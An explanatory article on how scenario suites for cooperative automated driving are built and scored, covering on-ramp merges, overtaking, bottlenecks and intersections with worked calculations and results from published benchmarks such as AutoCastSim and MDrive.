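# Scenario suites for cooperative automated driving: how merging, overtaking and bottleneck tests are built and used to compare planners

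## What a cooperative driving scenario suite is

A scenario suite is a fixed set of traffic situations, with rules for running and scoring them, that researchers use to test the software that plans an automated vehicle's motion. Each situation, or scenario, consists of a road layout, the vehicles' starting states and goals, and a time limit. Cooperative suites contain situations that go badly unless vehicles adjust to one another, as when a car joins a motorway from an on-ramp, a fast car comes up behind a slow one, or two cars meet where the road has room for only one. Every planner starts from the same states under the same rules, so researchers can learn something about the planners from differences in their scores.

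### The planner's part

Classical automated-driving software works in three stages in sequence. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of nearby objects. The planner uses that list to compute the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Control then calculates the steering, throttle and braking that keep the vehicle on that path.

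*CoInCar-Sim* (Naumann, Poggenhans and colleagues, 2018), which presents an open-source simulator for cooperative planners, defines the planner's inputs and outputs. The planner receives an array of object states, each with an identifier, a class such as car or truck, a shape, a position and a heading. It returns a series of future positions and headings, relative to the vehicle's current ones, each with the time at which the vehicle should reach it. The simulator contains neither perception nor control, but a layer of software around each planner can imitate their faults, such as a short sensor range, a slippery road or a lost radio message. With those faults switched off, a misread camera image cannot cause a collision, so a collision points to a bad decision.

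Many newer systems do not have these separate parts. *MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a suite for end-to-end systems, in which learned software handles everything from sensor data to driving. Entrants to Mobility Lab's public *MDrive* challenge had to submit models that turn raw sensor data, and optionally messages from other vehicles, into driving actions. The suite's code still lists these systems as planners, so "planner" can mean either a separate planning component or a whole end-to-end system. When an end-to-end planner fails a merge, it may have decided badly or may not have detected the other car.

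### Cooperation with and without messages

Burger, Orzechowski and colleagues (2017), in *Rating Cooperative Driving*, count an action as cooperative if a road user takes it knowingly and willingly to bring the group closer to the best shared use of the road. They measure this by giving each vehicle a utility, made up of comfort, efficiency and safety, and combining the utilities into a total. In the simplest form, a non-cooperative vehicle B maximises its own utility u_B, while a cooperative one maximises a weighted sum Σ w_i u_i over all vehicles i. The idea comes from an earlier definition by Düring and Pascheka, who compare the total with a reference behaviour and exclude whatever law or physics forces on the driver, such as legally required braking.

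In their on-ramp example, vehicle A comes up the ramp at 70 km/h to join the right lane, where vehicle B is approaching at 130 km/h. The left lane is empty. B has priority, and with ordinary cruise control and lane keeping it would hold its course unless there was a risk of collision.

In implicit cooperation, B's planner infers from A's position and movement that A is about to merge. It estimates how bad hard braking or hard acceleration would be for A, and compares B's own options of speeding up, braking, or changing lanes. B moves to the left lane and A merges smoothly, without any message between them. The weakness is that B has to guess whether a car driving close to its lane marking is about to cross it. A also has to guess what B will do. If A brakes to let B through while B changes lanes to let A in, both give way unnecessarily.

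In explicit cooperation, A and B agree on the merge by exchanging messages over V2X, the radio link between vehicles or between vehicles and roadside equipment. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for lane changes that also applies to merging. All vehicles broadcast their planned paths at least once a second. If A works out from these broadcasts that it cannot merge well alone but could with B's help, it sends a request every 100 milliseconds, stating the manoeuvre and when it should end. B accepts by sending a response, or declines by carrying on and sending its next ordinary message. If A gets no answer within half a second, it gives up. If B accepts, A confirms, B acknowledges, and both carry out their parts.

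In the simulated lane changes of Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, the helping vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. This slows it by about 7 km/h and, five seconds after braking starts, leaves it 9 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. If B arrives 60 km/h faster than A, such mild braking may well be too little. A can then let B pass and request that the next vehicle in the lane widen the gap behind B.

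Researchers often sort message-based cooperation by the four classes of J3216, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. The on-ramp merge can take any of the four forms:

- **Status-sharing:** B broadcasts what it knows about the present, such as its position and speed.
- **Intent-sharing:** B also broadcasts what it will do next. As *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains, the sender then drives as announced however the receiver responds, so A gains a better forecast and nothing more.
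- **Agreement-seeking:** A and B exchange messages until they have a common plan, as in the protocol above.
- **Prescriptive cooperation:** an authority gives the order. In the account of *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023), a road operator instructs B, and B complies without any need for agreement. *CoSafe* (2026) applies this class to a roadside unit that sends a replacement path to each vehicle flagged as unsafe.

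These classes assume that vehicles exchange messages, so they exclude B's silent lane change, but Burger and colleagues' scheme includes it. They separate cooperation by information (sharing what one sees, or also what one intends) from cooperation by manoeuvre, which they rank in three levels. B's lane change belongs to the lowest level, cooperative planning. The next is negotiated cooperation, in which vehicles exchange possible manoeuvres and what each is worth to them. The highest is collaboration, in which every vehicle's utility has equal weight. *Structuring Cooperative Behavior Planning Implementations for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Grossjohann and colleagues, 2015) had earlier presented a matrix with two dimensions: the communication channel, from unintended gestures through indicators and horns to V2X, and what the vehicles take into account, from single actions to options open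 to negotiation.

Researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" differently. Burger and colleagues treat a flashing indicator as explicit communication, whereas Ulbrich and colleagues found no agreement on whether it is. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) also applies "implicit" to some radio protocols, in which vehicles exchange planned paths or options with assigned costs and must infer from the replies whether the others will cooperate. Two planners described as "implicit" may therefore differ in whether they use radio, which is worth checking before comparing them.

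### One merge at three levels of description

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of scenario description. A functional scenario is written in words so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range, and can also include probability distributions or conditions that link the parameters. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, and only concrete scenarios can be run as tests.

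For the on-ramp merge, the functional scenario might read: "A car on an on-ramp merges onto a two-lane motorway, where a faster car approaches from behind in the right lane." The other two levels could then look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the merging lane | 150 to 350 m | 250 m |
| Speed of A | 60 to 100 km/h | 70 km/h |
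| Speed of B | 90 to 130 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Distance of B behind A | 20 to 100 m | 60 m |
| Condition | B is faster than A | holds |

One logical scenario yields many concrete ones. With steps of 50 m for the lane, 10 km/h for the speeds and 20 m for the distance, each quantity has five values, which makes 625 combinations. The condition removes 75 of them, and a suite's author has to decide which of the remaining 550 to keep.

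Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, place a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and logical levels. An abstract scenario sets formal constraints on what happens, such as vehicle A ending up in the right lane ahead of vehicle B, but leaves open how it happens. They also distinguish two meanings of "concrete scenario". It can mean a scenario that fixes the whole course of events, with a function C giving the complete traffic scene C(t) at every time t. It can also mean one that fixes only the starting scene S₀ and lets the vehicles' driving models, together written as φ, produce the rest, so that the scene at time t is φ(t, S₀). Under the second meaning, replacing one planner with another changes φ, so the same concrete scenario takes a different course.

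Cooperative suites need the second reading. As Naumann and colleagues argue, nobody can fully script a cooperative scenario in advance, because the other road users react to the vehicle under study. In a merge, for example, drivers in the main lane open a gap only if they notice that another vehicle wants to enter. A scenario author can specify only the first scene and a goal for each vehicle.

### Closed loop, open loop and the vehicles under test

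In an open-loop test, researchers give the planner a recorded scene and compare the path it proposes with the path the recorded vehicle took. The proposed path does not change the scene. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the planner's decision and updates the scene, and the planner makes its next decision from there.

Suppose a recording shows B moving left and A merging ahead of it. A planner that would let B pass and bring A in behind it gets a large open-loop error, although its plan may be safe. Another planner that stays close to the recorded path but cuts in a little earlier gets a small error. In real traffic B might have had to brake hard for it, but the recorded B never brakes. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about shared sensor data. A roadside warning about a hidden pedestrian is useful because it allows timely braking, which open-loop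 measures cannot capture. Open-loop measures are still useful, and the MDrive software of Coscoy and colleagues can report them, including how accurately a system detects objects and how far its planned positions lie from the recorded ones. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, considers closed-loop tests necessary for evaluating the driving that results from perception, rather than the quality of perception itself.

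A closed-loop test can have one vehicle under test or several. Conventional simulators test one, surrounded by traffic that follows simple driver models. *CoSel* (2026) uses both kinds of suite in its evaluation. In V2Xverse-85, a single vehicle gets help from one roadside unit. In MDrive, the evaluated system controls up to eight connected vehicles in a scene.

Knies and Diermeyer (2020), in *Data-Driven Test Scenario Generation for Cooperative Maneuver Planning on Highways*, apply the planner to every vehicle in the scenario, four at most, because a planner should behave sensibly both when it needs help and when it can give it. In the on-ramp merge, a planner that only ever drives vehicle A could score well without ever making room for another vehicle. They acknowledge that their approach tests the planner only against driving like its own. Two copies with the same odd habit may work well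 together but run into problems with a human driver, so they suggest using a simple reactive model to control some of the vehicles in later work.

A single planner can control several vehicles under test. CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning problems, allows this for a whole group of vehicles while all other traffic follows a predefined course. Because the planner decides how every vehicle in the group moves, it doesn't have to predict their movements or negotiate between them. In this respect its task is easier than when separate copies of a planner each control one car.

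### From a road competition to scenario suites

The 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, held in the Netherlands that May, was a forerunner of these suites, run on real roads. Teams from universities and industry brought their own vehicles and control software, but all had to support a common protocol for messages over ITS-G5, a radio standard for vehicles. *Cooperative Automated Maneuvering at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2017) describes the challenge's two tasks.

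On the motorway, two columns of vehicles approached roadworks that closed the left lane. The limits were 80 km/h on the left and 60 km/h on the right until a roadside message slowed both columns to 40 km/h. The organisers' pace cars, one at the head of each column, adjusted speeds and relative positions so that every run began the same way. The left pace car then requested the merge. Each vehicle in the right column paired up with the nearest one ahead of it in the left lane and fell back to open part of a gap. The organisers had designed the protocol in stages because vehicles at the tail must brake very hard if a whole column opens its gaps at once, while merging one vehicle at a time takes too long. The second task was a T-intersection without traffic lights, where vehicles approached on course for a collision and had to adjust their speeds to avoid it without coming to a full stop.

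This is close to a scenario suite because it has repeatable starts, common rules and an assessment of each team. But there were only two scenarios, and the design assumed that every vehicle cooperates. Road trials are also expensive, hard to repeat exactly, and unsuitable for planners that cannot yet compute in real time. Naumann and colleagues used simulation for these reasons.

Simulation made it practical to test planners in more scenarios, but for years few researchers used many. Knies and Diermeyer observed in 2020 that published cooperative planners had each been demonstrated on only a small number of scenarios. A planner that worked in those scenarios might fail in others, and the scenarios themselves might never occur in real traffic. Existing test collections were mostly designed to find dangerous situations, or to score the tested vehicle alone without measuring its effect on surrounding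 traffic. Knies and Diermeyer therefore built a catalogue of scenarios from recorded motorway traffic. In 2026, Coscoy and colleagues still found too little variety of behaviour and interaction in closed-loop suites. Their suite, MDrive, includes the scenarios from InterDrive, a 2025 suite for vehicles that negotiate with one another, and adds two further sets.

| Suite | Year | Situations | Vehicles under test | What the planner receives |
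|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of Knies and Diermeyer | 2020 | Motorway sections with two or three lanes, some with an entrance lane | All, at most four | Road layout, positions, lanes and speeds; a desired speed as goal |
| InterDrive | 2025 | 46 scenarios that call for negotiation | Several connected vehicles | Sensor data, with messages as an option |
| MDrive, Interaction set | 2026 | 112 scenarios, among them on-ramp merges, roundabouts, work zones and intersection deadlocks | Several, up to eight across MDrive | Sensor data, with messages as an option |
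| MDrive, V2XPnP set | 2026 | 67 scenarios rebuilt from recorded drives of connected vehicles | Several, up to eight across MDrive | The same, with roadside lidar as a further option |

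## Choosing the situations: what merging, overtaking and bottlenecks each test

Merging, overtaking and passing a bottleneck all make vehicles compete for road space. Merging vehicles need a gap in moving traffic, overtaking vehicles need a stretch of the neighbouring lane, and vehicles at a bottleneck need a fixed stretch of road that has room for only one at a time. A planner may handle one of these situations well and another badly, so anyone building a suite needs to know which ability each situation tests and what makes that situation harder.

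| Aspect | Merging | Overtaking | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | On-ramp, or a lane that ends at an obstacle | Several lanes in one direction, or one lane each way | Two-way road narrowed by parked cars or roadworks |
| Contested space | A gap in the main lane | The passing lane, for as long as the pass lasts | The narrow stretch |
| Right of way | Main lane | Traffic already in the passing lane, including oncoming traffic | Traffic whose own lane is free; unclear if the road narrows on both sides |
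| Ability tested | Opening a gap and timing the entry | Choosing a lane, judging oncoming traffic, allowing for hidden vehicles | Agreeing on who passes first |
| Typical failures | Stopping at the end of the lane; forcing others to brake hard | Head-on collision; staying stuck behind the obstacle | Both vehicles enter, or both wait |
| Harder with | Short merging lane, large speed difference, dense or aggressive traffic | Short view ahead, fast oncoming traffic, small speed advantage | Nearly equal arrival times, long narrowing, queues |

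### Merging

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research organisations, sets two conditions for a good cooperative merge in *Use Cases* (2023). A merge is safe if the gaps between vehicles always stay above a safety threshold, and smooth if no vehicle brakes or accelerates abruptly. A planner can therefore fail a merge without causing a collision.

Strunz, Heinovski and Dressler, in *CoOP*, a method that lets a column of closely spaced vehicles overtake on a motorway, give a formula for the space a lane change needs to the rear. It also works for a merge. Suppose vehicle A enters at speed v_A and vehicle B approaches from behind at a higher speed v_B. The distance between them must be at least

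d_min = (v_B − v_A)² / (2b) + v_B·T_r + v_A·T_g

Here b is the braking B's driver can reasonably accept, T_r is the driver's reaction time, and T_g is the time gap the driver likes to keep. The first term is how much B closes in on A while slowing to A's speed. The second is how far B travels before it starts to brake, and the third is the following distance that should remain at the end.

In the on-ramp example used earlier, A drives at 70 km/h and B at 130 km/h. With mild braking of 2 m/s² and one second for each of the two times, the formula gives 69 + 36 + 19, or about 125 metres, but B is only 60 metres behind. Speeding up first doesn't help A, because B comes 52 metres closer while A accelerates to 100 km/h at 2 m/s². A can enter ahead of B only if B changes lanes or brakes much harder.

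A can also wait for B to pass, which solves the problem without cooperation if the lane behind B is empty. To test cooperation, a scenario author has to rule this out, for instance by putting a dense column of cars behind B.

In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) designed merging and motorway-exit scenarios that no automated vehicle could solve alone. One automated vehicle has to slow down and hold back the aggressive drivers behind it, while the others speed up to make room. In their experiments, the merging vehicle has a simulated human driver and the planner controls only vehicles already on the motorway, so the test measures only how well the planner makes a gap for another driver.

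Valiente and colleagues vary the difficulty through the simulated human drivers. Conservative drivers keep a time gap of 3 seconds and a distance of at least 6 metres, while aggressive drivers keep half a second and at least 1 metre. One earlier planner in their comparison crashed in 1.1% of episodes among conservative drivers, 9.4% among moderate ones and 14.8% among aggressive ones. Planners trained only among conservative drivers did badly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these planners had learned to rely on the human drivers to make gaps, because those drivers usually gave way. A merging test among drivers who usually give way may therefore show little about whether a planner can open a gap itself.

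A merge can also happen without a ramp or a main lane with priority. Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a "double merge" on a three-lane road. Four parked vehicles block the left and right lanes, and two cars approach at 25 m/s, each aiming to keep its lane and speed. Both must move into the middle lane.

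The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. The hierarchical version groups single actions, such as braking or changing lanes, into larger manoeuvres, such as overtaking or making room. Across 30 runs per setting, the ordinary search did better with few iterations, but the hierarchical one found better plans with more than roughly 100. The ordinary search also got worse when it planned further ahead. Long random sequences of actions nearly always ended in a collision, so almost every action scored poorly. The car then braked to a standstill as the safest choice, a failure that scores based only on collisions would miss.

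### Overtaking

Overtaking on a motorway mainly tests lane choice. In the overtaking scenario of Kurzer and colleagues, three cars drive in the right lane at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. From back to front, their desired speeds are 25, 20 and 15 m/s. If both faster cars move into the middle lane, the fastest soon gets stuck behind the second fastest.

Each car runs its own copy of the planner, which maximises a weighted sum of all the cars' rewards. The car's own reward has weight 1, and the other cars' rewards have weight λ, a cooperation factor from 0 (selfish) to 1 (all cars count equally). With λ = 1, the planner found a solution that uses all three lanes. The rear car moves two lanes left, passes the other two cars and returns. The middle car moves one lane left, passes the front car and also returns. The front car adjusts its speed to make room.

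Strunz and colleagues divide overtaking into four phases: deciding, changing lanes to the left, passing, and changing back. A vehicle that finds no room to return can stay in the passing lane on a motorway, but not on a road with one lane in each direction, where oncoming traffic uses that lane and has priority.

*Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) includes a typical overtaking example. On a suburban road with lanes 4 metres wide, a car with a target speed of 12 m/s catches up with a slower one as an oncoming car approaches. A second oncoming car follows at 8 m/s. The planner has to decide whether to overtake before, between or after the two oncoming cars, and it refines its path as its predictions become more certain.

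Simple arithmetic gives the length of clear road it needs. Let the overtaking car drive at v_E, the slow car at v_L and the oncoming car at v_O, and let g be the distance the overtaking car must gain, from pulling out behind the slow car to pulling in ahead of it. The pass takes g / (v_E − v_L) seconds. During that time the overtaking and oncoming cars together cover

g · (v_E + v_O) / (v_E − v_L)

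Suppose an overtaking car drives at 12 m/s, an oncoming car drives at 8 m/s, and the overtaking car must gain 40 metres on a slow car. If the slow car drives at 7 m/s, the pass takes 8 seconds and requires 160 metres of clear road. If it drives at 9 m/s, the pass takes 13 seconds and requires 267 metres, so a small change in one speed can make the scenario much harder. The slow car could also help by slowing to 5 m/s, which would cut the requirement to 114 metres.

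The planner must also have a clear view over that distance. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) uses predicted sight distance to warn drivers of unsafe overtaking on country roads. A scenario suite can shorten the view with a bend, a hill or a large vehicle.

### Overtaking with a blocked view: AutoCastSim

*AutoCast* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses three scenarios with a blocked view, taken from a US government list of typical pre-crash situations. In the overtaking scenario, a stopped truck forces a car into the oncoming lane and hides a vehicle approaching in that lane. In the second, a car turns left across oncoming traffic hidden by a truck waiting to turn the other way. In the third, a car drives straight into an intersection while another, hidden behind a truck, runs a red light.

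The truck shares what its lidar detects, but the hidden vehicle can't send messages. Qiu and colleagues set the hidden vehicle's speed to 20, 30 or 40 km/h and had it arrive up to two seconds before or after the tested car, which gave 24 configurations per scenario. They distinguished four outcomes: safe passage, a near miss at less than 2 metres, a crash, and deadlock, which occurred only in overtaking and left both vehicles stopped and unable to proceed.

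In light traffic and without shared data, the car overtook safely in 20% of configurations. About 5% ended in a crash, 20% in a near miss, and the rest in deadlock. With shared data, there were no crashes or deadlocks, and about 5% ended in a near miss. At 20 km/h, the car had an average of 13.3 seconds to react with the data, compared with 0.31 seconds without it.

The remaining near misses were harmless. The car had information about the oncoming vehicle well in advance and stopped close to its path so that it could pull out as soon as the vehicle had passed. A fixed 2-metre threshold counts this sensible behaviour as a fault.

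In *COOPERNAUT*, Cui, Qiu and colleagues (2022) turned the three scenarios into a benchmark called AutoCastSim. They tested learned end-to-end planners on a fixed set of 27 dangerous configurations per scenario, in three repeated runs. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a collision or a long standstill. The table compares their planner, which receives compressed lidar data from up to three neighbours, with one that uses only the car's own sensors.

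| Scenario | Success without sharing | Success with sharing | Collisions without sharing | Collisions with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 45.3% | 90.5% | 35.8% | 4.5% |
| Left turn | 40.3% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 18.1% |
| Red-light violation | 47.3% | 80.7% | 51.4% | 17.7% |

In overtaking without sharing, 81% of runs end in success or collision, so the car must have stalled or run out of time in the other 19%. That share is 4% for the left turn and 1% for the red-light violation. The difference fits the road layout, since a car behind a stopped truck can avoid danger by staying where it is, an option that a car already crossing an intersection doesn't have.

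These scenarios test cooperation through shared information. The tested car gets a better view, but the oncoming driver doesn't negotiate, and no vehicle has to give anything up. *Selective Communication for Cooperative Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2023) reuses the three scenarios with 30 background vehicles. The truck and the background traffic can still share data, but the vehicle on the collision course can't. A high score in AutoCastSim therefore doesn't show that a planner would slow down to let another vehicle overtake.

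### Bottlenecks with two cars

*Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) finds the contested space on a narrow road geometrically. The method plots a path for a vehicle coming from each end, keeping each path as close as possible to the parked cars and road edge on that vehicle's own side. Where the two paths overlap, the vehicles can't pass each other. The spaces between the overlaps are meeting gaps. If a gap is too short for all the moving vehicles to pass one another, the automated vehicle should pull into it and wait.

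Right of way changes the best solution. *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) computes the optimal pair of paths through a narrowing twice, once with no priority and once with priority for the car on the left. A suite's author must therefore specify the priority along with the road layout. A scenario with a clear priority rule partly tests whether the planner obeys it, while in a scenario without one the vehicles have to determine the order from their positions and speeds.

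The bottleneck test of Kurzer and colleagues is simple enough to work through by hand. A parked car blocks one lane at the 100-metre mark. The car controlled by the planner starts in that lane at 5 metres, driving at 10 m/s. An oncoming car starts at 195 metres, so both cars start 95 metres from the parked car. The oncoming car drives at a constant speed, set between 5 and 17 m/s for each run.

If the planned car holds its speed, it arrives after 95 / 10 = 9.5 seconds. The oncoming car takes 19 seconds at 5 m/s and 5.6 seconds at 17 m/s. The planned car arrives first only if the oncoming car drives slower than 10 m/s, and at exactly 10 m/s they arrive together.

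But the planned car's desired speed is 15 m/s, and it can move the tie by accelerating. At an assumed 1 m/s², it reaches 15 m/s in 5 seconds and arrives after about 7.2 seconds, which moves the tie to 95 / 7.2, or roughly 13 m/s.

| Oncoming car's speed | Its arrival | If the planned car holds 10 m/s | If the planned car accelerates to 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 19.0 s | Planned car first by 9.5 s | Planned car first by 11.8 s |
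| 8 m/s | 11.9 s | Planned car first by 2.4 s | Planned car first by 4.7 s |
| 10 m/s | 9.5 s | Tie | Planned car first by 2.3 s |
| 12 m/s | 7.9 s | Oncoming car first by 1.6 s | Planned car first by 0.8 s |
| 15 m/s | 6.3 s | Oncoming car first by 3.2 s | Oncoming car first by 0.8 s |
| 17 m/s | 5.6 s | Oncoming car first by 3.9 s | Oncoming car first by 1.6 s |

To go first, the planned car has to arrive first and also get past the parked car and back into its own lane before the oncoming car reaches it. A lead of 0.8 seconds would leave very little room for that, so in practice the planned car should start giving way at a somewhat lower oncoming speed than the one at which both cars would arrive together. The scenario is hardest at oncoming speeds between about 10 and 13 m/s, where which car should go first depends on how the planned car drives.

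The oncoming car in this experiment never reacts, although the planner assumes that other drivers will cooperate. Kurzer and colleagues tested whether this wrong assumption would cause trouble. The planned car sped up and went first when the oncoming car was slow, but changed its plan and let the oncoming car through when that car was fast. The planner could adapt because it starts a new search at every step, so the plan soon changes if the oncoming car fails to slow down.

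This is good evidence that replanning can make up for a wrong expectation, at least with one oncoming car at constant speed. It is weaker evidence that two cars can agree on who goes first, because the oncoming driver's behaviour is fixed and the planned car only has to judge it correctly. A driver who first slows down and then speeds up again would be a harder test.

### Bottlenecks with queues

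When dense traffic queues on both sides of a bottleneck, the problem becomes how many cars to let through before the direction changes. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (Baumann, Beyerer and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant for a two-way street where roadworks block one lane. Traffic in the free lane has priority, so the blocked queue moves only when someone in the free lane gives way. Giving way is risky because any number of cars may follow the first one through.

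A message saying "I want to pass" would be of little use, since every driver in the blocked queue wants that. Baumann and colleagues instead have a connected automated vehicle (CAV) in the blocked queue promise to stop. The procedure works as follows:

1. The first CAV in the free lane, the "inviter", broadcasts an invitation. Its passengers have set the largest number of cars they are willing to let through, for example five.
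2. Other CAVs reply with their positions in the two queues.
3. The inviter chooses the CAV furthest back in the blocked queue that is still within the limit. If that is the fourth car, the inviter asks it to stop when it reaches the roadworks.
4. The fourth car, now the "returner", accepts. The inviter stops, and the three cars ahead of the returner drive through.
5. The returner stops at the roadworks, and the free lane moves again.

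Both sides benefit because the returner moves up the queue and the inviter has a known limit on how many cars it will have to wait for. Human drivers don't need any equipment, since they only see one car give way and later another car stop.

After waiting, the inviter also tells CAVs behind it that they may follow without giving way. In the simpler version of the assistant, this permission covers as many places in the queue as the inviter's own limit. In the "counting" version, it covers only as many places as there were cars that came through from the other side.

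Baumann and colleagues simulated both versions with 11,016 combinations of four parameters: the CAV share (the fraction of vehicles that are CAVs), the passengers' limits, and the chances that a human driver gives way in the free lane or the blocked one. Each combination ran for 50,000 turns, where a turn is one car passing or one change of direction. They measured the balance of the flow as

φ = 2 · (cars from the free lane / all cars) − 1

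A value of 1 means that only the free lane moves, 0 that both move equally, and −1 that only the blocked lane moves.

The flow approached balance as the CAV share rose towards 100%. With assertive human drivers in the free lane and careful ones in the blocked lane, which the authors consider the likely case, φ improved by about 0.01 for each percentage point of CAVs above 10%. The counting version came closer to balance than the simpler version, in which the inviter might let only two cars through and then bring many more along behind it.

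At low CAV shares, the assistant sometimes made the flow from the two lanes less even. In one case, human drivers gave way 10% of the time in the free lane and 12% in the blocked lane. Without any CAVs, the flow was almost even, at φ = 0.08. With a CAV share of 10%, φ rose above 0.22, and the free lane's part of the traffic grew from 54% to more than 61%. The human drivers had been passing in groups of eight or more, and CAVs with low limits broke up the groups from the blocked lane. A suite that tests such an assistant at only one CAV share could easily miss this effect.

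The simulation counts turns, so it can't give waiting times. Frequent changes of direction cause longer delays at a long bottleneck, which has to empty before traffic can flow the other way. Equal flow is also a questionable goal when far more cars arrive from one side, as the authors acknowledge. Still, unlike the two-car bottleneck, the experiment tests whether a rule for giving way remains fair when hundreds of drivers use it one after another.

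### Intersections and roundabouts

Intersections add paths that cross. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compares crossing with merging by how far away a car with priority must be for a car without priority to go first. If the car without priority needs T seconds to clear the contested area and the other approaches at the speed limit v, the approaching car must be at least v·T away when their paths only cross, and at least v·T + B(v) away when they merge, where B(v) is the braking distance from speed v. Merging requires the extra distance because the entering car stays on the other's route.

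At 50 km/h, with T = 4 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², this distance is 56 metres for crossing and 75 metres for merging. If the car with priority is closer than that, the car without priority must wait unless the other car helps.

Intersections also have several contested areas and more than two parties, so each car can end up waiting for the next one in a circle. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026) avoids this with a central controller. Each incoming lane has a negotiation zone, where a car must agree on its speed profile with the controller or switch to a backup mode. The intersection itself contains conflict zones that only one car may occupy at a time. The controller schedules cars in order of arrival and gives them reservations that don't overlap. Because the cars don't have to agree on an order among themselves, a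 test of such a scheme mainly shows whether they keep to their time slots.

A roundabout is a series of low-speed merges, usually with priority for the cars already inside. It also has exits, so a car waiting to enter has to predict whether an approaching car will leave first, and a queue at one exit can block the entries behind it.

### Checking whether a scenario needs cooperation

A scenario can look cooperative without requiring any cooperation. In the two-car bottleneck with the oncoming car at 5 m/s, the planned car reaches the parked car while the oncoming car is still 47 metres away, so a planner that ignores cooperation would do just as well as one that cooperates.

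In *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner (2018) ran each scenario twice, once with the planner assuming that other vehicles would hold their speed and once with it assuming that they would cooperate. They then compared how far all the vehicles deviated from their desired speeds.

Their bottleneck differs from the earlier one in that parked cars narrow the road but leave room for two cars to pass if the oncoming one moves to the right. The planner can choose any sideways shift, including less than a full lane. When it assumed the oncoming car would keep a constant speed, its own car braked heavily, let the other through and then accelerated again. When it assumed the oncoming car would cooperate, both cars slowed slightly and passed each other at the narrow point.

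In the merge, a parked car blocks the planned car's lane while two other cars drive in the next lane. With the constant-speed assumption, the planned car nearly stopped. With the cooperative assumption, the front car in the next lane sped up a little, the rear car slowed slightly, and the planned car merged between them with little braking.

Kurzer and colleagues judged the difference from speed curves. A suite's author could put a number on it by adding up the deviations:

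D = Σ_i ∫ |v_i(t) − v_i,des| dt

Here v_i(t) is the speed of vehicle i at time t and v_i,des is its desired speed. If D is about the same in both runs, the scenario doesn't need cooperation, at least not for smooth traffic. If D is much lower in the cooperative run, the scenario is a useful test of cooperation. A weak planner may fail to find the cooperative solution, so the check is worth repeating with a second planner. Collisions and deadlocks need separate counts, because D doesn't measure crashes and grows without limit while cars stand still.

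The runs vary both what the planner expects of other vehicles and what those vehicles actually do. In one mismatched case, the hierarchical planner of Kurzer and colleagues expected cooperation from a driver who offered none, and coped by replanning. The opposite mistake, expecting no cooperation from a driver who would offer it, can bring both vehicles to a stop. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, point out that two vehicles approaching a narrowing can easily end up in deadlock if they ignore each other's intentions. Each brakes because it expects the other to keep coming. A planner that treats the other car as a fixed obstacle may therefore seem only cautious against a driver who holds speed, but get stuck when it meets a car running the same planner.

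## Setting the number of vehicles and the difficulty

A merge or a bottleneck can involve two vehicles or twenty. A scenario can't be used to tell good planners from bad ones if it has so few vehicles that every planner succeeds, or so many that good planners fail too. Adding vehicles also makes several parts of the planning problem grow, at very different rates.

### How the joint problem grows

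If n vehicles each choose one of k actions at every step, there are k^n possible joint actions per step. Any two vehicles may conflict, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. If all the vehicles must pass the same point one after another, they can do so in up to n! orders.

In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021), each automated car has five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. With k = 5, the numbers are:

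| Vehicles | Joint actions per step | Pairs | Passing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 625 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 28 | 40,320 |

Looking two steps ahead squares the number of joint actions, giving about 153 billion for eight vehicles. The number of vehicle pairs grows much more slowly as vehicles are added. In *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026) add one collision constraint for each pair of robots, and the work per iteration grows in proportion to the number of constraints. They plan for teams of up to 200 robots, or 19,900 pairs.

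Planners rarely search all the joint actions. The safety check in the on-ramp study goes through the automated cars one at a time, starting with the most urgent, and keeps the earlier cars' choices fixed. For eight cars, it examines at most 40 actions instead of 390,625 combinations. This method can miss a solution in which a car checked early gives up something to help one checked later.

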